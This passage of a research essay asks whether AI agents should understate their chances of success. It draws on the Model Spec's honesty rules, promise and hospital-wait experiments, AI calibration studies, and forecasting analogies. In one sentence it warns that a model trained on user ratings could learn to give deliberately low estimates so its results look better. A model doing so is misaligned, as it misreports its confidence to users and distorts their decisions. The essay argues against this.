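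The argument from harm applies when no accurate estimate is available. A developer may have to choose between two models for a hospital, one that tends to overestimate its success rate by ten percentage points and one that tends to underestimate it by ten. Choosing the second is sensible and deceives nobody, since the model reports its actual estimate and the developer can publish the error. An agent with little evidence about its chances can also report a cautious lower limit, as long as it labels it as one: "From what I've seen so far, my chance of success is at least 60%. My best guess is about 90%."

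### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec rules out more than Saul's definition of lying would. It counts intentionally untrue statements as lies of commission, and deliberately withholding information as a lie of omission if the information would materially change the user's understanding. When the agent believes it has a 90% chance of success, saying "about 60%" is a lie of commission. "At least 60%" and "I might manage it", which Saul would call misleading, look like lies of omission, since knowing the 90% estimate could well decide whether the engineer hands over the bug. The Model Spec also asks the assistant to be forthright, especially where a reasonable user might find the facts surprising, and underpromising is meant to create such surprises.

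OpenAI prohibits white lies even when they are meant to make someone feel better. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. Replying "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" is a violation because the model lies to reduce his anxiety. In the approved reply, the model says that nobody can predict her response and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. An underpromise is too pessimistic rather than too hopeful, but it also misstates the odds to influence how the user will feel.

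The ban is a default that users and developers can override, but only with explicit instructions. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer doesn't want customers to know that its chatbot, Fred, runs on GPT-4, so the assistant tells a customer, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." A developer could presumably also instruct Fred to understate its chances of success. An instruction to "keep customers happy" wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't explicitly ask for false estimates. OpenAI adds that a developer who uses the model's output to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies.

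OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

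Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version that applies to low estimates given for the listener's own good. According to the passage, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. By that standard, the agent can tell the engineer that a 60% chance isn't worth two lost hours, but it shouldn't hide the 60% from her because it expects her to choose badly.

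Constantin reports that these rules describe how the models should behave, and that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

### Whether OpenAI's ranking rewards hedging

The 2025 Model Spec ranks five possible outcomes when a user asks a question. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI adds that the ranking doesn't mean the assistant should avoid expressing uncertainty.

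The ranking discourages needless hedging, because an assistant that knows the answer and hedges anyway gets the second-best outcome instead of the best. But an assistant that isn't sure has to weigh the chance of being right against the chance of being wrong. To do that, it needs to know how much better each outcome is than the next, which the ranking alone doesn't specify.

Suppose a developer turns the ranking into scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the assistant has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is 4*p* for a confident answer, 1 + 2*p* for a hedged answer and 2 for giving no answer. All three equal 2 when *p* is 50%. A confident answer has the highest expected score when *p* is above 50%, and giving no answer has the highest when *p* is below 50%, so hedging can only tie for the best score.

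Now suppose the developer makes a confident wrong answer much worse, at −8 points, and leaves the other scores alone. The order is the same, but the best policy changes:

| Chance of being right | Best reply with equal steps | Best reply if a confident error scores −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | No answer (2.0) | No answer (2.0) |
| 70% | Confident answer (2.8) | Hedged answer (2.4) |
| 95% | Confident answer (3.8) | Confident answer (3.4) |

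With the harsher penalty, the assistant should hedge whenever its chance of being right is between 50% and 90%. In general, a confident answer beats a hedged one when

*p* × (gain from confidence if right) > (1 − *p*) × (loss from confidence if wrong)

so a developer who wants more hedging can get it by raising the penalty for confident errors, without changing the ranking at all.

OpenAI's examples suggest that it wants a harsh penalty for confident errors. In its example of a hard competition problem, a confident wrong solution is a violation, while a flawed solution is a minor issue if the assistant points out the assumption it is unsure about. A needless hedge is also only a minor issue. OpenAI also wants the assistant to express uncertainty more explicitly when a mistake could cost a lot of money or cause physical harm.

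Hedging doesn't always excuse a wrong or unhelpful answer. If a user asks for an MD5 hash, giving a wrong one is a violation even if the assistant starts with "I believe it's", and giving it confidently is worse. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the assistant should give the likely reasons and add that neither company has confirmed them, rather than just replying that it's hard to say and all speculation.

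None of this rewards underpromising. Under the harsher scores, an assistant with a 95% chance of being right would average 3.4 points for a confident answer and 2.9 for a hedged one, so it would lose half a point by understating its confidence. But the ranking has only two levels of confidence, so it treats "about 60%" and "about 85%" alike as hedged answers. Training on this ranking alone would not reward a model for choosing the accurate one.

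The default against giving percentages leaves a similar gap. "I think I can fix this" could describe a 65% chance or an 85% chance. The vaguer wording may suit a model whose percentages are unreliable, and OpenAI is generally wary of false precision, preferring "over 100 species" or "100-150 species" to "127 species" when nobody knows the exact count. But it also makes an underpromise hard to detect, because a developer can't compare "I think" with a success rate until someone decides what percentage it stands for. An engineer who needs to know whether the chance is above two in three should therefore ask for a percentage, which the rules allow the agent to give.

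## Whether people are happier when results beat the estimate

Experiments on promises mostly contradict the usual argument for underpromising, that people enjoy a result more when it beats the estimate. An experiment on hospital waits supports moderately overestimating the wait, and experiments with AI assistants have had mixed results. None of these experiments tested an assistant's stated chance of success, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

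### Promises broken, kept and exceeded

PsyPost's *Just keep your promises* (2014) describes an experiment, published by Gneezy and Epley in 2014, in which people recalled one promise that someone had broken, one that someone had kept and one that someone had exceeded, then rated how happy they were with the person who made each. Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* describes a chart, apparently of these ratings, with a scale from −5 to 5. Broken promises scored about −3 at the time, kept promises 4 and exceeded promises 3. When people looked back later, the scores were about −2, 3 and 3.5.

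People may remember broken promises that mattered more to them than the others, which would exaggerate the difference. A laboratory task avoided this problem by giving everyone the same promise. Students could earn money for each of 40 puzzles solved, but didn't have time to do them all. A helper promised to solve 10, then solved 5, 10 or 15 on the researchers' instructions. Students whose helper solved 15 were no happier than those whose helper solved 10, although the extra puzzles earned them more money. According to Chicago Booth, they also didn't think the helper had worked any harder.

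The task involved only 60 students across the three outcomes, so it could have missed a small benefit from exceeding a promise. It was also quite artificial. Big Think's *Why you should be skeptical of a new study* points out that the "puzzles" were just counting zeros in a table and that people might respond differently to extra effort in a lasting relationship.

In another experiment, people imagined buying concert tickets for row 10 and then getting that row, a better one (9, 7 or 5) or a worse one (11, 13 or 15). Better seats didn't make them more satisfied or more likely to recommend the company, and they were slightly less positive about better seats than about the promised ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *No Extra Credit for Delivering on Promises*. Worse seats annoyed them regardless of how much worse they were. If people react to deadlines in the same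 way, a fix that arrives five minutes late may annoy a customer nearly as much as one an hour late.

Gneezy and Epley varied the result and kept the promise the same, whereas an underpromiser changes the promise. Suppose an agent is going to fix eight bugs out of ten. If the engineer using it reacts as the students did, she will be annoyed if it promised ten, and equally content if it promised eight or six. So if the agent knows it will fix eight, it gains nothing by promising six. If it doesn't know, it has a good reason to promise fewer, because it is then less likely to break its word, but that reason doesn't depend on her enjoying a pleasant surprise.

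Expectations seem to work differently from promises, as Gneezy told Time. In Government Executive's *How Promises Work* (2014), Epley gives the example of a boss who expects an employee to work only on Friday and thinks better of one who also comes in on Saturday. If the employee had promised to work on Saturday, the boss would be happier still, because keeping a promise shows that someone is reliable. Epley calls this extra credit a "fairness premium". It makes a kept promise so valuable that exceeding it adds very little.

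The distinction between commitments and forecasts is a problem for supporters of underpromising. An agent can honestly commit to less than it expects to achieve, but exceeding that commitment should earn it little credit. Beating a forecast might please the engineer more, but the agent can only plan to do that by giving her a forecast it believes is too low.

Exceeding expectations may not make people happier. In a related experiment by Epley and Nadav Klein, described in Chicago Booth's *It (Sort Of) Pays to Be Nice*, concertgoers rated a fictional character who gave nothing, $10 or $20 when the suggested donation was $10. They liked him no better for giving $20 than for giving $10, although he hadn't promised anything. But the raters were judging his character and received nothing from him, whereas an engineer benefits when her login page works again sooner than she expected.

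### Waits in an emergency department

The best evidence for adding a moderate margin to an estimate comes from *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments* (Ansari, Debo and colleagues, 2022). At an urban hospital, software predicted how long each patient would wait. Some patients heard the median prediction, and others heard the 70% or 90% quantile. Hearing the median had no effect on satisfaction. Both longer estimates raised it, the 70% quantile most.

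The size of the benefit is unclear. DePaul University's *Emergency Room Patients’ Satisfaction Grows When They Are Given Wait Times* (2021) reports an 18% gain from announcing waits, while the Tuck School of Business's *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments* reports 21% on average. Northwestern Engineering's *Boosting Patient Satisfaction in the Emergency Department* (2022) reports nearly 20% and describes a different design, in which staff gave no estimate in the first week, the software's estimate in the second, that estimate plus 20% in the third, and that estimate plus 40% in the fourth. If each group had its own week, a quieter waiting room in some weeks could explain part of the difference in satisfaction.

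Ansari and colleagues explain the result by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Patients compare their actual wait with the one they were told to expect, and an extra ten minutes upsets them more than ten minutes saved pleases them. This favours a longer estimate, but a longer estimate is also unpleasant to hear and leaves patients expecting a longer wait.

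A simple model shows how these effects combine. Say that each minute a patient is seen early adds one unit of satisfaction, each minute late takes away λ units, and each minute added to the announced wait takes away *k* units at the start. If *F*(*x*) is the chance of being seen within the announced time *x*, adding another minute is worthwhile as long as

*F*(*x*) + (1 − *F*(*x*)) × λ > *k*

If late minutes count double (λ = 2), the best announcement is the 90% quantile when *k* is 1.1, the 70% quantile when *k* is 1.3, and the median when *k* is 1.5. A small change in how much people dislike hearing a long estimate therefore changes the best margin a lot. Even if the 70% quantile was right for these patients, it may be wrong for an engineer waiting for a bug fix.

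Satisfaction in the hospital study could have risen just because fewer patients were disappointed, even if nobody enjoyed being seen early. If the predictions were accurate, half of the patients who heard the median waited longer than they had been told, compared with 30% of those who heard the 70% quantile. This explanation would fit what Gneezy and Epley found.

In that case, a hospital might get the same benefit by telling patients that seven in ten are seen within the announced time. Ansari and colleagues compared three lengths of wait, not different ways of explaining the number, so it isn't known whether patients would be equally satisfied.

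### The same assistant under different descriptions

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people like an AI assistant more when its description makes it sound less capable. Participants planned a holiday by text chat with an assistant that could look up hotels and flights. Most first read that the assistant was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. The rest read no such description.

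The researchers hired customer-support workers to type the assistant's replies and didn't tell them which description each participant had read, so the quality of the service didn't depend on the description. They excluded participants who suspected that they were talking to a human.

The main study had two experiments, the first with 140 participants and the second with 120. Another 80 people only read a description and said whether they would try the assistant. The table combines results from the first experiment with those 80 people's answers. All ratings are on a five-point scale.

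| Rating | Described as less competent | Described as highly competent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use, before using it | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease of use, after using it | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to try it, among people who hadn't used it | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The modest descriptions led to better ratings after use, but they also made people less willing to try the assistant. The participants who used it had to do so whichever description they read, because the researchers were paying them. A company that called its travel assistant a toddler might attract very few customers, even if those customers rated it highly.

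The second experiment suggests that a small understatement helps very little. Willingness to keep using the assistant was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler, 3.55 as a young student, 3.45 as a recent graduate and 3.35 as a trained professional. People who read no description thought the assistant was about as competent as a recent graduate. The young student description understated its competence but raised the rating by only 0.1 over the recent graduate description, which could easily be chance. Only the toddler description helped substantially, and it understated the assistant's ability far more than an agent does when it says 70% but believes 80%.

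More recent evidence with real models points the other way. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. An introductory page told each person that they would be using their actual model, a stronger one or a weaker one. They then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and make up funny acronyms.

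Before starting, people who thought they had a stronger model than they did rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who thought they had a weaker one. Using the model brought the two groups closer together, but the first group still rated it more highly at the end. This is more striking because that group had weaker models on average. (Nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest.)

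Two other studies of current systems give some support to each side. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of health advice, reports that messages disappointed people more when the description suggested advanced personalisation. The same messages could exceed expectations when described more modestly. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of chat-based search, found that satisfaction over the whole session correlated only weakly (0.142) with the share of prompts whose answers met or exceeded expectations. It correlated slightly more (0.192) with the time people spent writing their prompts.

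### Why the assistant experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as being happier. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people who expected a weak model raised their opinion of it after using it, while people who expected a strong one lowered theirs. A developer who asks users whether the assistant beat their expectations would conclude that underselling works, but one who asks how good the assistant is would conclude that it doesn't, because opinions of the undersold models started lower and never fully caught up.

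That doesn't explain why Khadpe's undersold assistant overtook the others. One possible reason is that its users could easily tell how well it had done, since by the end they had a hotel and two flights. A funny acronym is much harder to judge, so people may rely more on what they've heard about the model. Psychologists call this assimilation when a judgment moves towards the expectation, and contrast when it moves away.

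If this explanation is right, underpromising would work better for a login bug than for an essay. The engineer can log in and see that the fix works, however low the agent's estimate was. But a user who hears "this draft will probably be mediocre" may then find it mediocre. The size of the understatement could matter too, because describing an assistant as last year's model is much less extreme than describing it as a toddler.

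Waiting also differs from quality because a patient can compare an announced wait with a clock, and every extra minute is unpleasant in itself. Users don't experience an agent's 60% chance of failure that way. The hospital result is therefore more relevant to an agent's time estimates than to its estimates of success, especially when the user has nothing else to do while the agent works.

### Satisfaction is not warranted trust

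A user's trust is warranted if she relies on the assistant about as much as its performance justifies. Satisfaction can rise without a change in that performance. The hospital's longer estimates made patients happier but didn't get anyone treated sooner. Khadpe's participants got the same service under every description, but their willingness to keep using it differed by 0.83 points between groups. At least one of those groups must have been too willing or not willing enough.

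Morabito and colleagues tested this by comparing changes in people's opinions with the quality of the work they had produced. Opinions improved when the model met or exceeded expectations and when people became more confident about working with it, but the changes were almost unrelated to quality. GPT-5 assigned the quality scores, which had a correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings, so the study may have missed some real effect of quality. But the scores did show that stronger models produced better work, and users' changes in opinion didn't reflect this.

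A developer can't judge an assistant's estimates by user satisfaction alone. A model rewarded for high user ratings could learn to give low estimates because they make its results look better. US hospitals have a similar incentive to overestimate waits, because part of their funding from Medicare, a public health insurance programme, depends on patient satisfaction.

Estimates also affect what people do, so the estimate that pleases them most may not be the most useful. Iravani, who worked on the hospital experiment, warns against overestimating so much that patients consider leaving without treatment. Emergency departments in Hong Kong have announced the 95% quantile of recent waits, so patients usually wait less than the announced time. But *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements* estimates that announcing the median instead would help shorten the average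 wait and reduce the number of patients who leave before being seen. Some patients choose a hospital by its announced wait, and such a high quantile is a poor guide to where they will wait least.

### Using the same assistant every day

Loss aversion could make even perfectly calibrated estimates disappointing on average. Suppose the agent gives an accurate estimate of 80%, and the engineer's pleasure depends on the gap between the result and the estimate. A success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and disappointment counts double. Each fix then gives her 0.2 units of pleasure and each failure costs her 1.6, so the average is

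0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.6 = −0.16

If the agent said 67% instead, the average would be about zero, and if it said 50%, +0.2. This is the simplest argument for underpromising, and it may well be correct for a single bug.

But the engineer uses the agent every day, and once she learns to expect 80% when it reports 67%, she is back at −0.16. Debo expects patients to recognize the padding in a hospital's announcements too, so he and his colleagues have started to study announcements without it.

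People may also get used to results that beat the estimate, even if they never work out by exactly how much. Gneezy became interested in exceeded promises after noticing that Amazon's packages always arrived earlier than promised and that she didn't appreciate it. This is only one customer's experience, but receiving packages regularly is more like daily use of an assistant than doing a puzzle task with a stranger is.

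The experiments with assistants were too short to show whether this happens. Khadpe's conversations lasted 15 to 20 minutes and Morabito's participants had a single session, so neither group had time to compare dozens of estimates with results. Khadpe's assistant was also never set up to fail at the whole task. An engineer who sees an agent fail every week may care more about whether it warned her which bug fixes were likely to fail than about pleasant surprises.

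A company could test this by giving two groups of engineers the same agent for several months, with accurate estimates for one group and lowered estimates for the other. It would need to ask both groups how satisfied they are and how often they think the agent succeeds. If the lowered estimates still made people happier after they had learned the agent's real success rate, the case for underpromising would be much stronger.

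## How stated confidence changes what users decide

A low estimate affects whether the engineer hands over a bug and, later, how closely she reads the patch. In the experiments that directly compared overstated and understated confidence, both made people's decisions worse by similar amounts.

### Accepting bad work and rejecting good work

*From Text to Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that they reject. Overstated confidence tends to increase over-reliance, and understated confidence tends to increase under-reliance.

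These measures don't count time spent on needless checking. If the engineer spends an hour rereading a good patch and then merges it, she counts as relying on the agent correctly. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a study in which checking took 22.4% of the session.

Suppose a developer can review a patch in 20 minutes and always find any fault, but loses 120 minutes if she merges a broken one. A review is then worthwhile when the chance of a broken patch is above 20/120, or one in six. If the agent estimates a 95% chance that a patch works but reports 75%, she spends 20 minutes to avoid an expected loss of 6, so she wastes 14. If it estimates 75% but reports 95%, she skips the review and accepts an expected loss of 30 minutes to save 20, so she loses 10. Understatement is worse in this case, but overstatement would be worse if a broken patch lost her 200 minutes,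 because the understatement would then waste 10 minutes and the overstatement would lose her 30.

### Ten points too low, ten points too high

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each photo, participants picked a city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right on 70% of the photos for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photos, each person judged 30 more, without learning which answers were right.

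The table converts the published rates into numbers of photos.

| AI's average stated confidence | Changed to the AI's right answer (out of 21) | Changed to the AI's wrong answer (out of 9) | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 5.7 | 2.5 | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 5.6 | 3.7 | 7.2 points |

Understating confidence by ten points removed nearly half of the AI's benefit to people, slightly more than overstating did. People who saw the low numbers took the AI's wrong advice about as often as those who saw accurate numbers. That counts against the idea that low estimates are safer, though with 42 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect.

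(Li and colleagues put the "disuse rate" for the underconfident AI at 83%, which sounds worse than it was. The figure apparently includes photos on which people had already picked the right city and had nothing to change.)

Most people didn't notice the bias and thought the AI's stated confidence was about right. Only 12 of the 42 who worked with the underconfident AI recognised that its confidence was too low, and 11 of the 42 who worked with the overconfident one recognised that it was too high.

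In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on the practice photos. About three-quarters of those with a biased AI now recognised the bias, but recognising it hardly helped them. Accuracy rose by 7.0 points with the underconfident AI and 8.0 with the overconfident one, compared with 12.5 with the well-calibrated one. People who knew that the AI was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice, but also less of its right advice. Those who knew that it was underconfident should have followed its advice more often, but barely did. Both groups trusted the AI's predictions less than people in the first experiment had, although the predictions were no worse.

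This is a problem for the view that underpromising is harmless as long as the company announces it. People who are told that an assistant understates its chances may doubt the assistant instead of adjusting its estimates upward. But the warning gave people only the direction of the bias and an example in which the gap was 20 points, twice the real one. An engineer who knows that her agent always subtracts exactly 30 points might correct for it better.

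### What people learn from experience

With enough feedback, people can correct for a steady bias without being warned about it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people brief animations of coloured dots. An AI guessed which colour had the most dots and stated its confidence, and participants judged whether the guess was right. The colours were equally common, so the stated confidence was the participants' only clue. They got feedback after each of the 50 rounds.

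By the last ten rounds, bias in the AI's confidence made almost no difference to people's accuracy. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, accuracy rose from 62% to 88% among people whose AI was underconfident, from 55% to 87% among those whose AI was overconfident, and from 62% to 86% among those whose AI's confidence wasn't shifted either way.

Li and Steyvers model the way people interpret stated confidence as

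log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the confidence the AI states, *v* is the person's own estimate of the chance of success, *b* is their general trust in the AI, and *w* is the weight they give to *c*. After each round, the person adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to their surprise, which is the gap between the outcome (1 or 0) and *v*.

At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* averaged 0.69, so a typical participant took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. The same formula gives about 50% for a stated 30%, and about 83% for a stated 80%. New users may therefore already assume that an agent giving a low estimate is more likely to succeed than it says. If the agent underpromises, it succeeds more often than it predicts, and each unexpected success raises *b* until users are no longer surprised.

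An engineer would probably learn much more slowly, because she doesn't find out whether the agent would have fixed the bugs she chose to fix herself. The AI's confidence in the experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The experiment's settings imply an AUROC of roughly 0.99, while the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested scored between 0.51 and 0.64. Even with perfect feedback, 44% of participants never learned to use the AI's confidence when higher confidence meant that the AI was *less* likely to be right.

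A short run of bad estimates can have lasting effects. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had each person bet up to 10 cents per question on whether a simulated AI had correctly answered 60 invented questions that nobody could look up. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and stated 45–85% confidence when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. For some people, the AI's answers to questions 11 to 15 were instead either wrong with 70–100% confidence or right with 10–40% confidence.

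People who saw the AI make five confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for those who saw none. They also judged the AI correctly less often, 78% of the time instead of 89%. Five correct answers given with low confidence lowered bets much less, but they reduced later earnings nearly as much. Earnings fell from 5.2 cents per question to 4.2 after these answers, and to 4.0 after confident errors.

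An agent that takes the same amount off every estimate, say 30 points, would probably do less damage than those five hesitant answers, because its estimates would still rank its answers in the same order. The AI gave the five answers lower confidence than it usually gave its wrong ones, so for a while its estimates ranked the answers backwards.

Trust also recovered more slowly than judgment. Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors from one to nine. A single error had no clear effect. After nine, people judged the AI correctly 72% of the time up to question 40 and 84% after that, but they still bet a cent less than people who had seen no errors. Their winnings from question 19 onwards averaged $1.18, compared with $2.07.

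The distrust also spread to other subjects. When the AI made its confident errors only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets on the other subject fell by a little over half as much as bets on the subject with the errors. An agent that overstates its chances of success on database work may therefore also lose the engineer's trust on login bugs.

### Words instead of numbers

Users often see no number at all. They have to guess the model's confidence from its wording, and they do this badly.

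In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read answers from three language models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured each model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which participants didn't see. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60 compared with 0.75 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

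The researchers then instructed the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Readers' estimates followed the wording, so people do pay attention to hedges. But they also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent that states its doubt in the first sentence could therefore weaken it by adding a long, plausible explanation.

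When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording matched the model's hidden confidence, readers' estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most readers lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if you have a better alternative, as the engineer does when she can fix the bug herself.

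Hedges can also lower people's reliance far more than the speaker intends. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists phrases with percentages that apparently show how often people relied on an answer introduced that way:

| Phrase | Reliance |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
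| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the drop to 4% or 8% is too large for that. If an agent believes it has a 70% chance of being right and says "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's the session cookie", most people will probably ignore a suggestion that is more likely right than wrong. The agent's doubt is real, but reporting it this way has the same effect as a severe underpromise. In the same research, the hedges that chat models produced most often were "I'm not sure" and "I'm not entirely sure".

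A percentage is safer when the user has a threshold in mind, because she can compare it directly with that threshold and check it against results later. People still adjust the percentage, as the dot experiment showed, but everyone starts from the same number. None of these experiments tested ranges, though in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's survey, wide ranges made developers look less competent. An agent can also combine a number with words: "About 70%. I'm fairly sure it's the session cookie, but I haven't been able to reproduce the bug."

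### Handing over a whole job

In all of these experiments, people had an answer to judge. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) points out that delegating a task differs from taking advice because the agent also plans and carries out the work, and that most earlier research kept the human as the decision maker. Before the engineer hands over a bug, she has no patch to compare with her own ideas, so the assistant's estimate of success may matter more.

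Users weigh an AI's stated confidence against their confidence in their own judgment. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. A small understatement by the AI is therefore most likely to change the decision of someone who thinks she and the AI are about equally good at the task.

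Her attitude towards delegating may also affect how she judges the result. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study, measured how comfortable people were with delegating before a work session. People who were more comfortable tended to be more confident in their output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their output was no more complete or valid. A novice who distrusted AI completed 63% of the work and gave the lowest possible ratings for success and confidence. An accurate estimate of the finished work might have helped people at both extremes, although the study didn't test this.

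Users also care about things that an estimated chance of success doesn't cover, such as whether an agent will send an email in their name without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave an agent wide freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted to approve irreversible actions. When it acted without showing them first, they regretted delegating, even if they rated the result as successful.

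### Rain forecasts and icy roads

Weather forecasters have been giving people everyday probabilities for much longer than AI has. Overstating the chance of rain resembles underpromising, because it makes a bad outcome seem more likely than it is.

Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of forecasts for 42 US locations with rainfall records. When the same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right.

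The bias matters to people who act on small risks. Suppose getting wet is ten times as bad for you as carrying an umbrella, so carrying one is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 10%. If you trust the 20% forecasts, you will carry it every time, even though leaving it at home would be only about half as bad on average.

Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias came from how software adjusted the forecasts, though it may look like deliberate caution, since people mind unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. The forecasters edited descriptions such as "partly cloudy", and the software then changed the underlying numbers as little as possible to fit. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated all low chances as nearly the same.

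Forecasters do seem to issue too many *warnings* on purpose. According to LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), they generally consider missing a dangerous event worse than raising a false alarm. It also describes in detail what appears to be the false-alarm experiment that LeClerc and Joslyn published a year later.

In that experiment, 354 people did a 60-night version of the road-salting task that Grounds used. Salting still cost $1,000 a night, but the penalty for an unsalted freeze was $5,000, so salting paid off when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A decision aid recommended salting whenever the chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Some groups also saw the probability of freezing.

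| Aid recommends salting from | Nights it recommended salting | Share of those nights that froze | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 32% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 36% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 40% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 47% | $1,042 | $997 |

(The costs are what people's decisions would cost on average, given the forecast probabilities.)

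The most cautious aid recommended salting so often that its advice carried almost no information. Of the nights on which it recommended salting, 32% froze, compared with 30% of all 60 nights. People who had only this advice did no better than people who had none. Both groups' costs averaged $1,084, more than the $1,000 they would have spent by salting every night.

Adding the probability to the advice saved people between $39 and $59 a night at every threshold. Even with the most cautious advice, people who also saw the probability did about as well as the best group that saw only advice. Milder overcaution did little visible harm. LeClerc and Joslyn found that slightly fewer false alarms didn't significantly improve decisions or make people more likely to follow the advice.

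Every probability that people saw was the real one, so the experiment gives no support to an assistant that lowers it.

The comparison with weather has other limits. People find out whether it rained regardless of what they decided, but a user who doesn't give an agent a task never sees whether it would have succeeded, so a wet bias is easier to notice than an agent's understatement. A forecaster also can't influence the rain, whereas an agent can try harder or give up early. Finally, failing to warn of a tornado can kill people, which justifies far more false alarms than the risk of a failed bug fix usually does.

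### When warnings lose their force

People can quickly stop following cautious advice, even when it is right. In an earlier version of the salting task, the aid used the best threshold for the costs involved. Nearly 60% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms, because salting was worth it even at fairly low chances of freezing. On average, participants followed the aid for only three nights before abandoning it.

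Something similar may happen with coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to warnings as they saw more of them. *Waypoint* cites evidence that developers who see more code changes from agents approve more of them and comment less on individual lines. Some of this may be justified if the agents have earned developers' trust, but it also means a developer may overlook an important warning.

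An underpromising agent makes this worse, because its users have a good reason to discount its doubts. Suppose the engineer has learned that the agent usually takes 30 points off, and she now adds them back. One day it faces an unusually risky change to the payment system. It believes its chance of success is 40% and, because the risk is serious, reports exactly that. She reads it as 70%, which is above her threshold of two in three, and hands over the job. With her usual costs of an hour gained or two hours lost, she can expect to lose

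0.6 × 120 − 0.4 × 60 = 48 minutes

and she has no way to see that this 40% is different from all the others. The same thing would happen if the developer fixed the bias in an update without telling her.

False alarms don't always make people ignore later warnings. LeClerc cites research on hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would do so again. Drivers also tolerated a warning system's false alarms better when they could tell what had set it off. An agent might therefore keep its warnings credible by giving the reason for each one. If it says a change has a 40% chance of working because no test covers the refund code, the engineer can check whether such a test exists. If the change works anyway, she has less reason to dismiss the next warning.

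## How to train estimates that are accurate in both directions

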